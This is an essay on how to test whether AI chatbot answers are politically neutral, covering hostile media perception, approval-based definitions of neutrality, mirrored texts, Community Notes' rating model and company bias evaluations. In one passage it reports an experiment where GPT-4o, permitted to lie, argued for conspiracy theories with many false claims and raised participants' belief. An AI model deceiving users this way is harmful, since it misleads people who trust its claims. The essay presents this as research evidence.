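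Each side approved of the balanced answer less than of an argument for its own position, but by under 10% on average. The gap was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving money from the police to social services.

Stray and colleagues attribute these large losses to people disapproving of any answer that includes the other side, not to bias in the answers. Some comments support this. One participant rejected a balanced answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period." But the researchers rule out bias because each side always got a paragraph, and a paragraph can still make a weak case. Some conservatives may have thought the answers on abortion left out their best arguments.

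People who strongly disliked a balanced answer complained more often that it was one-sided than that it showed false balance, the researchers' term for treating both sides as reasonable when they aren't. The researchers looked at cases where a participant's average rating across all seven statements was 0.25 or lower. These made up 4% of the ratings of balanced answers, or about 150 cases, compared with 14% for one-sided arguments. In 45% of the balanced-answer cases, the participant's comment described the answer as one-sided or unbalanced, while 10% objected to false balance.

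Many of these participants were probably showing hostile media perception, since they saw a text with equal space for each side as one-sided. The figures are rough because a language model sorted the comments without access to the answers, so the sorting could not separate justified complaints from unjustified ones, and because a comment could fall into several categories. This reaction was rare, at about 2% of all readings of balanced answers, although that figure would not include people with milder objections.

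### Why hostile perception did not sink the balanced answer

The survey's sample and questions may have kept hostile perceptions low. Participants came from a general research panel, and the researchers sorted them with two-option questions that did not record how strongly they felt. Someone who slightly preferred stricter gun laws counted the same as someone who campaigned for them. When Christen and colleagues studied the UPS strike, people who only had a preference did not show the hostile media effect. Most participants in the PARETO study also held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions.

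Respondents also had little reason to worry about the text's influence. The survey asked them to imagine that an AI had given the answer to someone's question, and nothing suggested that millions of others would read it. Gunther and Schmitt found that hostile perceptions disappeared when people thought a news story was a student essay. But this explanation is somewhat uncertain, because Krismer found no significant overall difference for either reach or involvement.

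Participants stated their position on an issue just before reading an answer about it, which may have had the opposite effect by putting them in a more partisan frame of mind. If so, the balanced answer did well despite this.

The result may also depend on whether raters are asked about approval or slant. A supporter of the gun law can approve of an answer because it is clear and polite while still thinking it leans toward gun owners. A slant rating would reveal this, but an approval rating might not.

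The study offers some evidence on this, because two of the other statements were "This AI response is biased against my view" and "This AI response is fair." Stray and colleagues report that the balanced answer averaged above 0.60 with both sides on every statement, after they reversed the scores for the one about bias. People on each side therefore tended to disagree that the balanced answer was biased against them. This is the study's best evidence that hostile perception was weak, because the bias statement measures it almost directly.

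An average of 0.60 can still include many dissatisfied readers. For example, 20% of a group might strongly disagree that the answer is biased against them, 35% disagree, 20% choose neither, 15% agree and 10% strongly agree. The score would be 0.60, even though a quarter of the group thought the answer was biased against them.

The statement about bias also had the weakest correlation with the others. Stray and colleagues attribute this to its reversed wording, which takes more effort to answer, and argue that all of the statements measure the same underlying attitude. They may be right, but people could also be distinguishing between bias and approval. This is harder to judge because the data include one-sided arguments. Participants would tend to approve of an argument for their own side, call it fair and find their view in it, which would make the statements correlate more strongly than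 they might for balanced answers alone.

The fairness ratings are harder to explain if there was no hostile perception. On average, people rated the balanced answer no more than 2% less fair than an argument for their own side. Stray and colleagues see this as a sign that balance has little downside. But if people judged fairness by whether an answer represented both sides, they should have found the balanced answer much fairer than the one-sided argument.

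A perceptual shift, *h*, could explain this. On the earlier −5 to +5 scale, suppose an argument for the gun law has a slant of +4 and a balanced answer has a slant of 0. A supporter whose perception shifts by 2 points sees them as +2 and −2. They seem equally far from the middle, so she might call them equally fair. Without the shift, she would see the balanced answer as clearly fairer.

This shows that good ratings from both sides are compatible with a considerable shift in readers' perceptions. It doesn't prove that their perceptions shifted that far, because people may call a text fair just because they agree with it.

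The rival explanation is that people can recognize a fair answer even when they disagree with part of it. Participants' comments give this some support. Among those who liked a balanced answer, 66% praised its balance, compared with 29% of those who liked a default answer. Of those who liked a balanced answer, 40% praised it for being impartial even though it did not simply take their side, about twice the share among those who liked a default answer.

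Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports similar evidence from a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Those who used an AI voter guide based on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Because they used the guide during a real election, low stakes are a less likely explanation for their ratings. However, an average across all voters doesn't show whether committed partisans on both sides agreed.

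Both explanations are probably partly right. People clearly responded to what the answers said, since their approval of one-sided and balanced answers differed so much. But Stray and colleagues did not vary how committed the readers were, whose name appeared on the answer or how large its audience seemed, so their results can't show how much approval would remain if these changed.

### From a survey to a chatbot people use

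Outside a survey, people usually know which company's chatbot they are using. Hearing that it leans against their party can affect their opinion of AI in general. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who read the strong partisan warning about ChatGPT were less willing to use AI again to challenge their political opinions, by 0.20 standard deviations, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10. These effects are small, but they came from a single short message. Two of the statements in the PARETO study asked whether participants could trust the AI and would use it again, so a public campaign against a company might lower those ratings even if its chatbot's answers stayed the same.

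People also ask chatbots their own questions, whereas participants in the study read answers to somebody else's. Approval was significantly lower when the question was charged. Someone who asks how a $15 minimum wage could benefit anyone may be more annoyed by a two-sided reply than a stranger reading it in a survey. But a real user can ask a follow-up if the first answer seems to ignore her concerns.

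The tested answers may also differ from those people get from commercial chatbots. To keep the comparison fair, Stray and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and removed formatting. Commercial chatbots add standing instructions, tools for finding information and personalization, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. When the project tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts, turning memory on changed the slant of answers by about 0.1 points more, on a seven-point scale, than asking the same question twice without it. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The differences in slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

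Language can also divide an audience. The Center for Human-Compatible AI cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar on Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed between Armenia and Azerbaijan. When asked which country it belongs to, language models gave different answers depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

If the two sides see different texts, their approval is weak evidence of neutrality. Suppose a chatbot gave every conservative the study's conservative argument and every liberal its liberal argument. Based on the study's averages, it would score 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, higher than the balanced answer in both groups. The personalization that researchers measured in ChatGPT was far weaker, but a tester who collects approval ratings from people's own accounts still needs to check that both sides are rating the same answer.

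## If neutrality means equal approval, does reader bias still matter?

Approval from both sides may be evidence that an AI answer is neutral in some other sense, such as presenting equally strong arguments for each side. In that case, reader bias matters because it can make the evidence misleading. But if neutrality is defined as approval from both sides, an answer that both sides approve of is neutral even if bias led them to approve of a bad answer. Similarly, a candidate who gets the most votes wins the election even if voters misunderstood the candidate's platform and chose badly.

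If approval is evidence of neutrality, hostile media perception is a source of error. When supporters of the gun law object to a balanced answer, their objection is misleading evidence, and the tester would want to correct for it. But if neutrality is defined as equal approval, the tester has no error to correct. The supporters don't accept the answer, so the developer has to look for one that suspicious readers will accept.

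### The case for defining neutrality as approval

Stray and colleagues defend the definition by asking what neutrality is for. A divorce mediator can't do her job if the husband is convinced that she sides with the wife, even if recordings show that she treated both spouses alike. Similarly, an AI that half the country refuses to consult can't serve as a shared source of information, however carefully its developer has balanced the arguments.

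Stray and colleagues also argue that a question that depends on contested values has no single objective answer. If so, a tester has no true midpoint from which to measure *h*. They reject one alternative, an AI that never changes anyone's political views, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

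This definition would be of little use if developers could win approval with bland or misleading answers. Stray and colleagues expect readers to prevent that by objecting to weak arguments for their own side and manipulative ones for the other. An answer that avoids both objections would contain the strongest honest case for each side. As evidence, they cite Martel and colleagues (2025), who found that political motives help crowdsourced fact-checking.

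The question readers are asked affects how much their hostility counts against an answer. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI published the idea in 2025, it proposed asking people whether an answer "fairly includes their perspective," and compared the goal to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. A supporter of the gun law could say yes to that question even if she disliked the half of the answer that presents the opponents' case. The 2026 study mainly asked whether readers approved of the answer, and she could withhold approval for any reason.

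Research on mediation only partly supports the argument. Stöcklin (2024), in *Redefining the neutral intermediary role*, draws on the Red Cross's work on releasing detainees in Yemen and emphasizes that neutrality helps build trust. But this means neutrality and trust are different things, since one helps produce the other.

Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), which Stray and colleagues cite for their view, further separates neutrality from approval. Kydd calls a mediator neutral if she has no preference between the outcomes the parties are fighting over, which doesn't depend on what the parties think of her. He then argues that the parties may not believe such a mediator. If she only wants to avoid a war, she has a reason to tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not it is true. A warning is more credible from a mediator who shares the listener's interests. Kydd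 uses this to explain why Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms in 1999 after an envoy from Russia, which was sympathetic to Serbia, told him to take the threat of a ground attack seriously.

Kydd's model covers only one part of a mediator's work, persuading a side to make concessions by telling it how determined its opponent is, so it is not a general case against neutral mediators. It does show that people may trust someone because she is on their side, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that mediators with close ties to a conflict can be effective. Mediators also have no settled definition of neutrality that AI developers could adopt. Cobb and Rifkin (1991) interviewed 15 mediators for *Practice and Paradox* and found that the mediators kept returning to justice, power and hidden interests when they described neutrality.

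Stray and colleagues do not always keep to their definition of neutrality as equal approval. They judged the balanced answers by their content when they ruled out bias because each side had a paragraph. They also call it unfair to give one side deliberately weak arguments, and this would presumably be unfair even if nobody noticed. Both remarks suggest that approval is partly a way of detecting fairness. If so, hostile perception can still mislead the tester.

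### When one side takes offense more easily

In the earlier model, an equal-approval answer moves toward whichever side is quicker to see hostility, so politicians can gain by accusing an AI of bias. The resulting change in the answer is a mistake if approval is only evidence of neutrality, but it is the change the developer should make if neutrality is defined as equal approval.

A defender can reply that a mediator also has to work hardest to win back the side that trusts her least. The answer can move only so far toward that side, because the other side's approval counts equally. In the gun-law example, the equal-approval answer scored 85 with each group. A campaign of accusations then raised the opponents' shift from 2 points to 4. If the answer stays the same, the opponents' approval drops to 65 while the supporters' remains at 85. Moving the answer one point toward the opponents brings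 both groups to 75.

The opponents get a friendlier answer but are less satisfied than they were before the campaign, so ordinary readers have little to gain from becoming suspicious. A politician who wanted a friendlier answer still gets one. The supporters' approval has fallen by 10 points, although neither their views nor the evidence has changed.

Stray and colleagues defend equal approval partly with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance," the idea that people should choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Equal approval is symmetrical, as Rawls's test requires, but someone who didn't know which side she would be on might still refuse a rule that rewards whichever side complains more. This defense therefore explains why a company that wants everyone's trust might make the concession, but not why the supporters should consider it fair.

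Approval is also hard to measure, even if neutrality is defined as equal approval. People who know their ratings will influence an AI can claim to disapprove of answers they find acceptable. Others may honestly approve of an unnamed model's answer in a survey but reject the same answer from a company they distrust. Anyone who uses this definition still has to decide whose approval counts and under what conditions.

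### When approval and accuracy differ

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight news articles about climate change. Four presented mainstream views and four presented alternative views. Two of the alternative articles described a secret agenda, and the other two argued against climate alarm. Participants chose headlines, read summaries of at least four articles and rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

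The researchers expected people with strong conspiracy beliefs to trust it less, because half of the articles would contradict them. In the first study, with 177 Americans, these people trusted it more than people with weak conspiracy beliefs did (5.48 versus 4.39). But the researchers had selected participants by their belief in conspiracies in general, and the two groups turned out to hold similar views on whether humans cause global warming.

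A second study therefore selected people by their beliefs about climate conspiracies. The chatbot presented climate conspiracy theories alongside mainstream reporting. The 23 believers gave it an average trust rating of 5.54, and the 35 people with weak beliefs gave it 4.54. Both averages were above the scale's midpoint of 4, so both groups found the chatbot fairly acceptable. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, Dubey warned that this approach risks giving misleading views the same weight as the scientific consensus, and said that balance on climate change is "not a neutral act in itself."

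The studies don't show that the mixture of articles caused the trust, because nobody used a version with only mainstream articles. Conspiracy believers may have liked chatbots more regardless of the articles. Participants had also read beforehand that such chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items," which may have influenced their ratings. In the first study, people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time than the others on three of the four mainstream articles, so trusting the chatbot didn't mean paying equal attention to all its articles.

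Infobot would have failed a strict test of equal approval, since believers trusted it a full point more than the other group did. If trust depends on the mixture of articles, a developer could close the gap by replacing some of the alternative articles with mainstream ones, which would also make the selection more accurate. But he would stop once the two groups' ratings matched, and whether that left one conspiracy article or three would depend on readers' reactions rather than on the evidence about climate change.

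Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth, but they argue that most real controversies are partly about values, because people disagree about which sources and methods to believe. They also think it is dangerous to exclude a widely held view, since a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy, though they make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence. Their main reply is that readers will object to misleading arguments and so push answers toward accuracy. They leave this claim for future research to test.

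*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against it. In one experiment, 814 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against the theory and allowed to lie. An automated fact-check rated 22.8% of the model's main factual claims as false when it argued for the theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against it. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and the AI making them as no more biased. Among those who heard these arguments, belief in the theory rose by an average of 11.9 points out of 100.

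These participants were undecided and heard only one side. Stray and colleagues rely on committed opponents, who have more reason to look for false claims and may know more about the subject. The experiment doesn't refute their prediction, but it shows that people without a stake in catching a falsehood often miss it. An approval test would probably also miss errors that neither side recognizes.

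In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the conspiracy theories fell to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. The instruction produced this improvement without using readers' ratings. A developer who cares about accuracy has good reason to test it separately from approval.

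### Equal treatment of unequal sides

An answer that both sides approve of equally may help the more powerful side keep its power. Suppose someone in 1900 could have asked an AI whether women should be allowed to vote. To win equal approval, its answer would have had to satisfy opponents of women's suffrage as much as supporters. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's argument that formally equal treatment, in the face of oppression, reproduces the status quo.

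Stray and colleagues reply first that equal approval protects minorities, who often have less power, because it gives each side the same weight whatever its size. This works only if the weaker side is also the smaller one. Suppose 10% of a population benefits from a law and wants to keep it, while the other 90% wants to repeal it. Each person in the privileged group counts nine times as much as each person outside it. They mention that a developer could instead make approval proportional to the size of each side, but that would remove the protection for minorities.

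Stray and colleagues also argue that favoring the weaker side would drive the stronger one to other sources, and that the two sides often disagree about which of them is weaker. A developer who wanted to correct for power would first have to settle that dispute. These are better reasons, but they will mainly convince people who already think a shared source of information matters more than helping the weaker side. Stray and colleagues accept that there may be situations where one side's approval should count for more.

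### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, also think no neutral midpoint exists, but they don't propose approval as a substitute. They argue that what looks neutral from one political perspective can look biased from another, that a moderate view is still a political position, and that staying out of a dispute helps the stronger side. AI adds technical obstacles. The people who select training data and rate answers have political views, and because a model's answers vary, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

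They borrow the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and they describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Can withhold information people need |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering the question | Can confuse or frustrate users |
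| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labeling a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Ignores users' particular needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own political leaning | Can reinforce existing biases |
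| One system | System transparency | Disclosing the system's overall biases | Does not remove them |
| All AI systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Can overload people or spread misinformation |

Fisher and colleagues take users' perceptions seriously but do not define neutrality by them. One reason they call full neutrality impossible is that people disagree about what looks neutral. They also note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so some users may not want a neutral one. They suggest that users' preferences could help a developer choose between techniques for a particular question, but warn that the majority's preferences might dominate.

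None of Fisher and colleagues' formal definitions of the eight techniques requires equal approval from opposed groups. The difference between neutrality and equal approval is clearest with reflective neutrality, in which a chatbot agrees with everyone. Such a chatbot might score highly with both sides, but Fisher and colleagues mark the technique as failing on fairness.

They also tested models without asking partisans for ratings, by having GPT-4o label the technique used in each answer. By these labels, GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21%. Hostile media perception among readers can't distort these labels, but GPT-4o was grading its own answers along with its competitors', and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

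Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" instead of a single neutrality score. It would list a system's leanings on issues such as economic and social ones, and possible sources of bias, such as its training data. Different countries would have their own versions. The researchers leave open who should decide what goes on the label, and that decision could become a political dispute.

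### Two meanings of a neutrality certificate

A company that certifies its chatbot as neutral could mean that both sides accept its answers, or that the answers favor neither side. An approval survey can directly support the first claim. The company would need to say which groups rated the answers, when, and what they knew about the source, because any of these could change the result.

Equal approval supports the claim that the text of the answers favors neither side only if the tester has reason to think that bias shifts the two groups' perceptions by similar amounts, or that any difference is too small to matter. A tester who defines neutrality as equal approval does not need that assumption, but has to give up the claim about the text.

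Different evidence would disprove the claim that a chatbot's answers favor neither side and the claim that both sides approve of them. If an auditor found that the chatbot consistently left out the best evidence for one side, its answers would favor the other side even if everyone still approved of them. If a party leader persuaded his followers to distrust the company, the answers would lose their approval even if the wording stayed the same.

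The Department of Energy's contract clause concerns whether an AI system favors a side. A vendor who offered equal approval ratings as proof of compliance would show that both sides accept its product, which the clause does not require.

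## How could a test separate the text from its readers?

A vendor who wants to show that an answer favors neither side has to measure the text's slant, *s*, separately from the two groups' perceptual shifts, *h*_A and *h*_B. Ratings of a single text aren't enough, because they provide two numbers for three unknowns. The missing information can come from a better survey, a statistical adjustment for viewpoint, or checks on the text that don't depend on partisans' reactions.

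### Changing what people read

Hiding the source is the easiest remedy. It removes the part of each shift caused by the source's name, but not the part caused by the reader's feelings about the issue.

A tester can also assign names at random to measure how much they affect ratings. Suppose opponents of the gun law rate an unnamed answer at +1.5 but rate it at +2.5 when it carries a company's name, while supporters rate it at −1.5 either way. The name added one point to *h*_A and nothing to *h*_B. The tester still doesn't know how much of the original +1.5 came from the text.

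Mirrored texts can answer that question, at least in part. To make one, a writer exchanges the sides. If the original puts supporters first, gives them an extra sentence and says that they "explain" while opponents "claim," the mirrored version does all of this for the opponents. An original with a slant of *s* then has a mirror with a slant of −*s*. If group A's shift stays the same, its ratings are:

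Original = s + h_A

Mirror = −s + h_A

Half the difference between these ratings is *s*, and half their sum is *h*_A. The same calculation for group B gives a second estimate of *s*.

An earlier example involved an article that opponents rated at +2 and supporters at −1. Those ratings fit a slant of 0, 0.5 or 1. Ratings of a mirrored version would show which is right:

| Opponents' rating of the mirror | Supporters' rating of the mirror | Slant of the original | Opponents' shift | Supporters' shift |
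|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The slants of a mirrored pair have to be opposites, unlike those of two unrelated articles, so only one solution remains. If the two groups give clearly different estimates of *s*, an assumption has failed. Perhaps one group became more suspicious when it read the second version.

This method is limited because a writer can swap the order, length and tone given to each side, but not the facts. If a study found fewer gun deaths after a similar law, there may be no equally good study that found more, and inventing one would make the text false. Mirroring can therefore detect a slant in how an answer presents its material, but not in which evidence it includes. A tester could write about an invented dispute instead, but readers would not already have a side in it.

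Reference texts are another way to measure the shifts. Suppose everyone accepts that an article is balanced, but opponents of the law rate it at +1.5 and supporters rate it at −0.5. A balanced article has a slant of 0, so those ratings are the two groups' shifts. If the groups then rate a chatbot's answer at +2 and 0, subtracting their shifts gives a slant of +0.5 from both.

Two reference texts can also show whether someone uses only part of the scale. Suppose an opponent rates texts with agreed slants of −3 and +3 at −1 and +2. Her ratings span three points instead of six and center on +0.5 instead of 0, so they follow the formula 0.5 + 0.5 × slant. If she rates an answer at +1, that corresponds to a slant of +1 on the full scale, but a rating of +2 corresponds to +3.

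The main difficulty is getting partisans to agree on the slant of the reference texts. If they could agree that an article was balanced, they would have little need for the test. They would more easily agree on which way two press releases lean, one from a gun-rights group and one from a gun-control group, but not on whether the two lean equally far. People may also be less suspicious of an open advocate than of a text that presents itself as neutral. If so, a shift measured on press releases won't apply to a chatbot's answer.

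### Asking about parts of the text

A tester can also try to reduce the shifts by changing the questions. In Litovsky's experiment with a report of a knife attack, average bias ratings were 3.13 out of 10 when people began with specific features and 4.56 when they began with the article as a whole. Judging the whole article first raised the ratings of its features to 3.9, mainly because people became more critical of the headline and the photograph.

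Asking about details first did not reliably improve the overall rating, which fell only from about 4.6 to 4.05 and may have done so by chance. A tester who wants careful judgments should therefore ask about details first and give those answers more weight than the overall rating.

The experiment is weak evidence about hostile perception in particular. Only 37 of the 102 participants took a side in the conflict, and the side they declared was not significantly related to which side they thought the article hurt. Participants who got the specific questions could also check the article, which may have mattered more than the questions' wording.

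Specific questions also work better for some complaints than for others. Participants gave the lowest bias ratings for the article's language (3.02) and the highest for leaving out relevant information (4.37). Readers can recheck a headline, but to decide what is missing they need an idea of what a complete article would include. Specific questions may therefore reduce misreading without settling disagreements about what fairness requires.

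Asking readers for several general impressions is unlikely to help, because such ratings moved together in the PARETO study. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same for judgments of a news report's accuracy, completeness and honesty. A better question is one whose answer someone else can check, such as "Which sentence misstates your side's position?" or "Which important argument is missing?"

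### Raters who don't have a side

A tester might use ratings from people with no stake in the issue. If these people had no shift of their own, their ratings would equal *s*, and the tester could calculate *h*_A and *h*_B by subtraction.

But a person who claims to be neutral may still have a leaning, as the Beirut experiment suggested. In Litovsky's sample, 65 people called themselves neutral on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. When asked how much each side was to blame, 10 mainly blamed Israel and 12 mainly blamed the Palestinians. About a third of the neutral raters therefore had a leaning that did not show when they were simply asked about sides.

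These leanings would roughly cancel out in an average, but only because the two numbers happened to be similar. A tester should ask neutral raters several indirect questions about the issue and report how the result changes without those who lean toward one side. But the raters who remain may know little about the subject. Litovsky's neutral participants rated the conflict's importance to them at only 2.5 out of 10. People like that may not notice when an answer omits one side's best argument.

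### When people distrust the survey

Partisans may also see bias in the questionnaire. Mayer (2019), in *Your Survey is Biased*, surveyed about 300 local officials in Colorado and Utah on energy and economic development, then asked them whether the survey was biased. Of these, 4.5% said it definitely was, and 31.9% said it probably was.

Some of the explanations resemble hostile media perception. Among the 68 officials who explained their answer, 17% complained of political bias, including one who wrote that "universities are run by leftists," while five thought the survey favored fossil fuel interests. Party made almost no difference to whether someone saw bias. The most common complaint, from 40%, was about the format, either that the available answers didn't cover their views or that they had no room to explain.

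The figures probably overstate how many people would have complained on their own, since the question suggested the possibility of bias. Only 14% of people responded, and those who didn't may have included people who distrust surveys. Still, the problem Mayer found matters for neutrality tests, because if one side trusts the researchers less, its members may give lower ratings to every text or stop halfway through. A tester can offer space for comments, ask people about the survey at the end and compare how many on each side drop out. These checks can warn the tester that one group was reacting to something other than the text's slant, though they can't reveal the slant itself.

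### Adjusting for viewpoint

The social network X has a statistical method for finding texts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Its Community Notes system lets users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original model, which predicts each rating as:

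Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater's intercept, i_u, reflects how generous that person is compared with other raters. The rater's factor, f_u, and the note's factor, f_n, are positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, is the approval left over after accounting for viewpoint and generosity.

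The model infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. It does this by choosing the numbers that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. A note gets a high intercept only if people with different viewpoints like it.

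Suppose μ is 0.30, supporters of the gun law have a factor of +1, opponents have a factor of −1, and nobody is unusually generous or harsh. These are the predictions for two notes on a post about the law:

| | One-sided note | Note both sides like |
|---|---|---|
| Note's intercept | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Note's factor | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| Supporter's rating | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.80 | 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.80 |
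| Opponent's rating | 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.40 = 0 | 0.30 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.70 |

With nine supporters and one opponent, the average ratings would be 0.72 and 0.79, so the notes would look about equally good. Their intercepts are much further apart, and only the second note would reach 0.40, the minimum for a note to count as helpful in the 2022 system.

The rater's intercept is the most useful part for a neutrality test. If opponents of the law are suspicious of everything they read, their low ratings lower their own intercepts instead of counting against each text. A simple comparison of approval doesn't correct for this.

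The model needs many ratings from each person to tell a harsh rater from someone who has seen a few bad notes. Wojcik and colleagues excluded people who had made fewer than 10 ratings and notes that had received fewer than five. Each participant in the PARETO study read only four answers, all on different issues. Researchers can ask people for their positions in a survey instead of inferring their viewpoints, but they still need more than a few ratings from each person to measure how generous that person is.

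Even with plenty of data, the note's intercept measures agreement between groups, not balance. Suppose both sides see a balanced note on gun control as hostile, although they rate other notes normally. Neither their opposing viewpoints nor a habit of rating harshly can explain why both dislike it, so the note gets a low intercept. A note with a false claim that both sides believe can get a high intercept, because nobody marks it down for the claim.

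The intercept also depends on where the viewpoint scale has its zero. If the zero were at the supporters' position, supporters would have a factor of 0 and opponents −2. The one-sided note's intercept could then be 0.50, high enough to pass, without any change in the predicted ratings. The penalties on large numbers determine where the zero falls, and they can pull it toward the larger group. A tester should therefore recruit equal numbers from each side or weight the groups equally.

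The adjustment selected notes with broader appeal. In a survey of Twitter users, these notes outperformed those chosen by simpler methods by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. A text can therefore score well in the model and still leave a large gap between the parties in the general public.

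People may also disagree along more than one line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second scale, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

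Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge. These notes had low intercepts with either one scale or two. But with only one scale, a tester would not see that people at one end of the second scale found them helpful. Similarly, an AI answer that quotes a public health agency could get equal approval from liberals and conservatives, yet divide people who trust the agency from those who don't.

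### Using partisans to find mistakes

Partisans may be more useful for finding errors than for giving an overall score. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) asked 2,380 Americans to flag false or misleading headlines in a list of 80 and explain each choice. Thirty of the headlines were false. The researchers measured political motivation by combining dislike of the other party, extreme positions on issues and political knowledge.

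The more motivated half of the participants wrote 10,259 flags, and the less motivated half wrote 5,305. The more motivated participants were more biased, flagging more headlines that hurt their own side. They were also more accurate, with 77% of their flags on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the less motivated half and about 38% expected from random flagging. The measure of motivation included political knowledge, but the results were broadly similar for hostility to the other party alone.

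Martel and colleagues also studied 461 tweets that users had flagged in the first months of Community Notes. Professional fact-checkers agreed with 79.4% of the notes calling a tweet misleading. Users with more extreme politics flagged more tweets but were not clearly more or less accurate. A later version of the research, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, adds that politically motivated users give high-quality ratings to other people's notes.

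The Community Notes data partly supports the hope that hostile readers will catch misleading arguments in an AI's answer. About two-thirds of the flags were on tweets that were both false and unfavorable to the flagging user's side, but another 16% were on tweets that were unfavorable and true. A tester should therefore have somebody check each complaint instead of counting them. Checking works when an answer contains a wrong number or misquotes a law, but it can't settle a complaint that the tone is unfair, because fact-checkers have no source that gives the right tone.

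### Checking the text without partisans

AI companies have mostly avoided the problem of hostile readers by using language models as graders. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for one party's healthcare policy and another for its rival's. A grader model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. It separately records whether each answer mentions opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help.

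This resembles mirroring, except that the tester swaps the sides in the question and lets the model write both answers. It doesn't require anyone to say where the political middle is. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

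A high score shows that a model helps both sides when they ask, but not that it gives a balanced answer to a neutral question about gun control. A model could write excellent essays for each side and still lean when nobody asks it to take a side. The test also treats equally strong answers as the ideal, which is harder to defend when the evidence clearly favors one side. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures could give quite different results.

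The choice of grader also affects the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which graded the main test, agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders agreed with each other in only 85% of a similar set. The models were more consistent, but two models can consistently make the same mistake. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and never did what the user asked, while Claude failed such pairs. Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4, so its low score partly reflects how strictly the grader treats vague answers.

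OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with varying political slants. According to The Decoder, a grader model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased) and checks it for five faults: dismissing the user's view, reinforcing it with charged language, stating political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason.

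OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, with strongly liberal prompts causing more than conservative ones. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports a 30% improvement over earlier models. Of the faults scored, only uneven coverage closely matches slant as a neutrality test would measure it. A model could lower its overall bias score by sounding less opinionated while still leaving out the same arguments.

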